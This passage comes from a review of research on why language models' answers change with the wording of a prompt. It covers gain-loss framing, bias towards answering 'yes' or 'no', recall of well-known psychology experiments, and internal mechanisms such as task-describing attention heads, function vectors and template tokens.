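The models' sensitivity to misspellings is some of the best evidence here for form-matching, since the errors convey almost nothing about the speaker. But Tjuatja and colleagues compared the models with trends from earlier research and did not give the altered questions to people. Scrambling nearly every long word in a sentence might well affect how some people answer. Some of the other question pairs differ in meaning as well as wording. One original question asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit,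 and the altered version asks whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. A person could consistently say no to both.

Later studies find that models differ from people, but they report different patterns. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models answering in English leaned towards "no" whether it meant agreement or disagreement, while people lean towards agreement. The results were unclear in German and Polish. Lin cites a study in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. In Hasan and colleagues' tests of logical inference, 15 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". A fixed preference for "yes" or "no" is not pragmatic inference, because it does not depend on what the question suggests. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports that research on survey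 bias has found both similarities to people and substantial differences.

### Gains and losses

In a classic experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the first programme is instead described as one in which 400 people will die, most people prefer the gamble.

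Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models this kind of choice about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each topic appeared in both wordings, and the models answered without first writing out their reasoning. All six chose the safe option less often when the prompt described losses. The drop ranged from 27 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 79 points (Llama 4 Maverick).

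The researchers also tested 198 students, who could open up to four cards with more information before choosing. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. The models therefore shifted in the same direction as people, but further. The comparison is rough because the students saw each topic in only one wording, and the gain scenarios always came first.

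More information reduced the effect of wording in some models. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 points with four. However, most of the cards gave reasons to prefer the safe option, which GPT-4.1 already chose every time with the gain wording, so the gap would have narrowed even if the model had remained just as sensitive to wording. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. With the loss wording, it chose the safe option less often as it received more information in that option's favour, which is hard to justify.

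People's response to this wording may not be a mistake. A reader might take "200 people are saved for certain" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die for certain" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the safe option really is better in the first description. Another reason, from Sher and McKenzie's argument, is that a speaker who mentions survivors may be recommending the programme.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similarly large effect from a rewording it describes as logically equivalent. Across 3,280 responses, the share choosing one of two options rose from 4.3% to 68.8%. The study had no human comparison, so it cannot show whether a shift of this size is reasonable.

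Reasoning appears to reduce this kind of sensitivity. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues (2026), in which gain and loss wording affected conversational models but not reasoning models. The reasoning models were more logically consistent but less like people, whose answers do change with the wording. If a speaker's choice of wording does carry information about what they think, ignoring the wording means losing that information.

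Wording can also affect models' answers even when such inferences should make no difference. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) asked models to make simple comparisons of quantities, with "more", "less" or "equal" as the correct answer, and found that the phrasing biased their errors in a particular direction. The correct answer to such a comparison depends only on the quantities, even if the phrasing suggests which answer the speaker expects.

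### Prompts that frame a task

The wording in the experiments above changed how a choice was described, but wording can also change how a model approaches a task. Kim and colleagues tested three small models on the inference task, using prompts that stressed agreement, contradiction or missing information. SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) gave 57% of the sentence pairs more than one label across the prompts, compared with 35% for Mistral 7B and 24% for Qwen3-4B.

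The results mostly shifted in the direction that the prompt emphasized. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B identified 80.7% of the contradictions. This rose to 97.0% with the prompt about contradiction and fell to 53.6% with the prompt about missing information. Overall accuracy was almost the same with the neutral and contradiction prompts (85.8% and 86.4%), so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

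In a second experiment, the models checked claims against a set of sentences. When the prompt stressed evidence against the claim, Mistral identified more of the false claims (29.9%, up from 10.8%) but fewer of the true ones (37.7%, down from 70.7%). In a third experiment, the models answered questions that required combining several facts. Prompts that described the problem as a comparison or a chain of reasoning had smaller and less consistent effects.

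A person told to look for contradictions would probably also find more of them, including some that were not there. These results therefore fit both the pragmatic account and task inference, in which the emphasis is evidence about which labels to expect. Kim and colleagues did not test people. They also did not try several paraphrases of each prompt, so some of the effects could come from particular words.

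### Could the resemblance be imitation?

A model may give human-like answers without interpreting wording as people do. Lin argues that similar answers do not show that the same process produced them, especially when the training text contains the questionnaires and experiments themselves. A model trained on accounts of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment could reproduce its result from memory.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran well-known psychology experiments with two kinds of prompt. One named the experiment, and the other presented the same task as routine work. Bose also replaced the textbook material with invented material of the same structure.

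The clearest result came from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which about a third of people's answers followed a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line. None of the three models conformed much when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt named it, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time with the textbook task and 39.2% of the time with the invented one. In some responses, it stated the right answer and then gave the group's. The two Llama models hardly changed.

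The gain-and-loss effect in gpt-oss-120B also depended on naming the experiment, but it was stronger with an invented story than with the original disease problem. Memory of the original wording cannot explain this difference, though a model that has learned the general finding could apply it to a new story. Bose tested only one model on this effect, and the experiment's name may have acted as an instruction.

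The models in the study by Chandramouli and Gernand needed no such hint. The famous disease problem alone cannot account for their results. It was one of four equally weighted topics, so it could contribute at most 25 points to a model's average gap, and all six gaps were larger. The models must have responded to the wording of the less familiar scenarios too.

Imitation and pragmatic inference may also be hard to separate in principle. A model can learn from text that people say "half empty" of glasses that were once full, and a competent listener uses the same regularity. The survey results are consistent with this, since the most human-like model was a base model, trained only to predict what people write. But imitation can explain only the changes that models share with people. Imitating people would be unlikely to change a model's moral judgements when "Case 1" becomes "(A)", or its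 opinions when two letters in a word are swapped.

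## Studies of model internals: how different wordings activate the same task

When two wordings lead a model to different answers, the model may have identified a different task for each, or identified the same task and carried it out badly for one. To find out which, researchers can record the activity inside an open model as it processes each wording, then alter that activity to see whether the answer changes.

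### How researchers read and alter a model's activity

A Transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Some of the updates come from attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. In the prompt "England: London; Japan:", one head might add information about Japan to the final colon's list, while another adds information about how England relates to London. The model uses that list to predict the next token.

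A head's output is also a list of numbers, but researchers can translate it into words with the logit lens. The model's last step converts a list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step early, to the output of a single head, and the highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the head contributes.

Even a readable output may have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, researchers use activation patching, which copies activity from one run of the model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, give the example of a prompt that pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then ends with "clean". A corrupted version pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so it no longer demonstrates opposites. They run the corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average output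 on intact prompts, and calculate

effect of the head = P("dirty" | corrupted prompt, with the patch) − P("dirty" | corrupted prompt).

If the patch makes "dirty" much more probable, the head helps the model produce opposites.

### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* applies both methods to prompt brittleness. It covers 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Different prompts for the same task gave very different results. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms varied by a factor of four, depending on the wording of the instruction or the number of demonstrations.

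The researchers found attention heads whose output, read through the logit lens, describes the task, and they call these lexical task heads. The examples below come from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the model used for most of the study's main results.

| Prompt | Head | Some of the highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| The capital city of Japan is | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan: | Layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
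| The company that produces Mini E is | Layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| The antonym of push is | Layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |
| narrow: wide; avoid: confront; revoke: grant; push: | Layer 13, head 22 | reverse, opposite |
| dog: dogs; shoe: shoes; mouse: | Layer 13, head 22 | multiple, extended |

On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. The result for demonstrations is more impressive because the list of countries and capitals doesn't contain the word "city", so the model must have worked out the relation. With an instruction about a "capital city", a head could produce "cities" by echoing the prompt.

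The criterion for a task head is loose, since only one of a head's ten highest-scoring words has to match a prepared list, and only on 10% of the prompts in a given style. The researchers wrote the lists themselves, but lists from three commercial language models picked out similar heads.

To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers averaged the heads' activity over many prompts, so that it would represent the task rather than a particular answer. They then amplified this average and patched it into a prompt containing only "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Activity from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, while activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, was much less effective.

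The comparison with a related task matters because a patch can change an answer without carrying a specific task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, describes a head in a Qwen model that seemed essential for adding and subtracting clock times. When Quirke copied the head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the addition answer became about 3.4 times as probable. But a patch from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target had a slightly larger effect, about 3.8 times, so the head was carrying general context rather than the operation.

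Quirke also found that patching methods work better on a prompt that leaves the task open than on one that already states a different task, so a bare "Japan:" is an easy case. The lexical task heads also worked in one harder test, in which the researchers amplified those associated with Python while the model was completing JavaScript programs. At a moderate strength, the model switched to Python 90% of the time, but at a higher strength it only repeated the word "Python".

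### Weak signals in failed prompts

Prompts that led to correct answers generally activated more of the task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that failed. For example, when the model had to name the company that made the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*, it sometimes gave the name of the film instead of the correct answer, Dodge. The researchers think the signal for "name the producer" was too weak to overcome a simple association between the car and the film.

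As the researchers added demonstrations, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active task heads in 14 of the 17 tasks. They suggest that these heads may be where the model accumulates the evidence in Bigelow and colleagues' formula. But extra demonstrations change many things inside a model at once, so the correlation only weakly supports that idea.

Repairing failed prompts provides stronger evidence. The researchers took prompts that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the task heads' activity with an amplified average from successful prompts. The model then answered some of the failed prompts correctly. Another group, the retrieval heads, produces output that decodes to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". As the task heads became more active, more of these retrieval heads began to favour the right answer. The task heads seem to determine which fact about Japan the retrieval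 heads look up.

However, a successful repair doesn't prove that a weak task signal caused the original failure. Strengthening the signal could also fix a prompt whose signal was normal but whose subject had an unusually strong association with something else, as the Bluesmobile does. Failed prompts may contain harder questions as well as less effective wording.

### When a prompt suggests two tasks

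Some failures came from competition between tasks. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a North Korean missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile. The intended task was to name the producer, but "North Korea" could also be the country of origin, and the model answered "America". Prompts with the Hwasong-6 pair activated the heads for producers less and the heads for countries more than prompts with clear pairs such as Gmail and Google did.

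The task-inference account predicts this kind of internal change, in which one task gains weight as another loses it. But the model weighed the evidence poorly. Apple is a producer and not a country, so the Siri pair fits only the intended task, while the Hwasong-6 pair fits both. An ideal Bayesian would have favoured the producer unless it considered the demonstrations very unreliable. The ambiguous pair came last, and models often give too much weight to recent demonstrations, as they did in the experiments with mixed labels.

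A second test gave the model lists of two numbers and asked it to infer which one to choose. When the demonstrations clearly called for the even number, it was right 94% of the time. When the even number also came first in every demonstration, its score fell to 0%, presumably because it always chose the first number. The researchers count this as failure, but those demonstrations fit both rules equally well, so the result shows that the model strongly prefers one reasonable interpretation over another.

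The words from the heads are also less convincing in this test. Heads for choosing the first number gave "first" and "starting", but the heads for choosing the even number gave "pair", "two" and "duo", which could describe a list of two numbers.

### Why a wording might give a weak signal

Weak activation is a plausible link between a prompt's wording and a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why one wording activates the heads less than another. The study's instructions suggest three possible reasons. One instruction uses "antithesis", a much rarer word than "opposite", and weak activation there would suggest form-matching. Another, for naming the country that a park is in, is just "Country?", which leaves more doubt about the task. A third is "Given an English word, can you translate it into French?" Taken literally, that is a yes-or-no question, so a weaker translation signal might reflect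 a different reading of the request.

The activity of other tasks' heads could help separate these explanations. In a Bayesian model, the task probabilities sum to one, so a wording that makes the intended task less likely must make some other task more likely. If a rare wording weakened the intended task's heads without strengthening any others, that would look more like a failure to recognise the phrase. The ambiguous prompts showed the Bayesian pattern, but the researchers had designed them to suggest a second task. They did not report the same comparison for ordinary paraphrases.

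### Different heads for instructions and demonstrations

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) found in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* that instructions and demonstrations rely on mostly different heads. This seems to conflict with the later finding that they share most of their task heads.

A function vector can make a model perform a task without any instruction or demonstration when it is added to the model's activity. To build one, researchers use patching to find the attention heads that do most to restore the right answer on prompts with shuffled labels, then add up those heads' average outputs. Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions, comparing each one with uninformative text of similar length and probability. In the best models, their instruction vectors raised accuracy on questions given alone from below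 20% to above 50%.

They then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for demonstrations. The two sets shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Four is still about ten times the overlap expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Both results can be right because the studies used different criteria to select heads. Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer and kept the top 20 across all tasks. The later study selected heads separately for each task, accepting any whose output described the task well enough to pass a threshold. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the heads chosen by these two methods hardly overlap. A model may therefore represent a task in more than one way, and instructions and demonstrations may share some of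 these representations. The lexical task heads vary widely in how much performance they recover, so other mechanisms may also be involved. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed.

Further training seems to affect the two mechanisms differently. In the OLMo 2 family, function vectors from demonstrations worked well even in the base model, while those from instructions became more effective after supervised training and again after training on preferences. Using both vectors together usually worked better than using either alone, which may help explain why combining instructions with examples gets good results. But in some models, adding the same vector twice helped about as much, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention rather than extra information.

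### How format enters the task representation

The function vector for a task also depends on the format of the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, using open-ended questions in English and in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different relations were very similar when they came from the same type of question. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

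They also looked for heads whose activity depended on the relation rather than the format, and built "concept vectors" from them. To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that mixed antonyms with translations into French. The model tended to translate, and they tried to push it towards antonyms. The results for the word "salty" were as follows.

| Source of the vector | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
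|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English prompts | "sweet" up 56 points | "sweet" up 49 points |
| Open-ended French prompts | The first part of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet" up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice prompts | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet" up 35 points |

The model therefore has a representation of "opposite" that is fairly independent of format, but that representation is not the main cause of its answers. Concept vectors could strengthen a task when the prompt already contained the relation, but they had almost no effect when it did not.

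The heads with the most influence on the answer mix the task with its format, but this is not clear evidence of form-matching, because a model has to represent the format somewhere to answer properly. A multiple-choice question calls for a letter in brackets, and a French prompt for a French word. The experiment would be better evidence about brittleness if the formats had differed only in something irrelevant, such as the colons in the study by Sclar and colleagues.

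### Which tokens carry the task

Models rely heavily on tokens such as a colon or the word "Answer", which give a reader almost no information about a news article. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, divided the demonstrations into template tokens such as "Article:" and "Answer:", stopwords (punctuation and common function words), and content words. They let the model process the whole prompt, then blocked the test question from attending to one kind of token, leaving the labels visible throughout.

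Blocking the content words lowered average accuracy by about 1 to 4 points in five models from the Llama, OpenLlama and Mistral families. Blocking the template tokens lowered it by 23 to 34 points. The effect varied greatly between datasets. Mistral's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 10.1% on a task with 14 topics but hardly changed on one that involved sorting questions by type. The newer Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, depended much less on the template. Across three datasets, it scored 81.4% with the template tokens blocked and 85.6% with the content words blocked.

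The content still matters because the template tokens take up information from it. By the time a model reaches "Answer:", it has read the article, and its representation of "Answer:" can include a summary. When Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the prompt, the four models they compared scored 5 to 18 points lower than when the words were only hidden from the test question. Changing a template token may therefore disrupt the place where the model gathers evidence about the task, as well as altering that evidence. This would help explain why a change that means nothing to a reader can have a large effect.

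They also replaced the template words with gibberish. Llama 13B averaged 70.4% with the normal template, 49.3% when every demonstration used the same gibberish, and 24.3% when each used different gibberish. This fits Tong and colleagues' theory, in which a repeated oddity does less harm than a new one in each demonstration. Form-matching also predicts this result, because repeated gibberish gives the model a pattern to continue.

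Some of the loss is probably due to scoring. With gibberish in the template, Llama 7B scored 11.4% on film reviews with only two possible labels. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was probably writing something other than a label. Similarly, deleting the template words, including those just before the answer, reduced accuracy to 0% in every model. Restoring that final cue brought accuracy back to its original level, so the models had not lost the ability to do the task.

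*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the examples in a prompt could put any of the tested models at the top of a ranking. Well-chosen separators increased the models' attention to the relevant part of the input, though this could be a result of understanding the prompt better rather than the cause. Naming the separator in the prompt also consistently improved performance, as task inference would predict, because it removes doubt about how to read the prompt.

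### Where the effects of paraphrasing arise

Paraphrases often produce similar activity in most of a model's layers. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) examines how a model's activity changes when a prompt asks about a different attribute of the same input. The researchers fitted a mathematical transformation to this change using a paraphrase of the new prompt, then used it to predict the activity under the original wording. In one model, this transformation worked almost as well as one fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA, which processes both images and text, this was true mainly of the deeper layers.

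Small remaining differences can still change an answer. Liu and Chu analyse them with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope. If h and h′ are a model's internal states under two wordings, then

change in log P(answer) ≈ slope · (h′ − h).

The change is therefore at most the slope's size multiplied by the distance between the states. This limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Two paraphrases can have nearly the same internal state and still lead to different answers if the slope is steep or two answers are almost tied. The formula applies whatever made the states differ, so it is compatible with any of the accounts.

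Changes late in the network can also introduce errors. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 five wordings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. Two wordings produced the right answer of 10, two produced 8, and the original produced 14. But under the original wording, the count decoded from the model's internal state was 10 just before a late layer that helps write the answer. Under one of the successful wordings, the count decoded at the same point was 8, but the model wrote 10.

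The model therefore answered wrongly under the original wording even though the right number was present late in the computation. Similarly, the probes by Pecher and colleagues found correct labels in the middle layers of models that answered wrongly. Something earlier in the network must also have differed between the wordings, because the same decoded number, 10, led to a wrong answer under one and a right answer under another. A weak task signal would not easily explain this error, because the model had evidently identified the task as counting.

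### When an internal signal is only a correlate

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) shows how easily an internal signal can suggest the wrong explanation. The study tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". The prompts varied the names, places and objects. The object shouldn't affect the answer, but the model failed on 42 of 45 prompts with "the keys" (93.3%) and only 19 of 255 with the other seven objects (7.5%).

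To look for a cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, each ideally tied to one concept. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys" and was on average 56 times as active in failed prompts as in successful ones. This suggested that the model had confused door keys with encryption keys, and that this had disrupted its choice of name.

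The explanation failed when they switched the feature off. Accuracy on the prompts about keys did not recover but fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. When they repeated the study with five random sets of prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature correlated most strongly with failure in only one set. The feature may simply have responded to the word "keys", and the cause of the failures may involve several features or an earlier layer.

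The 86-point gap may have a simpler explanation. People often write "the keys to the car" or "the keys to the house", so after "gave the keys to", GPT-2 may have predicted "the". The scoring program accepted only the expected name as the first word, so it would have marked "the" wrong even if a sensible ending followed. In that case, the object phrase would have changed the most natural continuation, and much of the gap would reflect the scoring rather than a failure to keep track of John and Mary.
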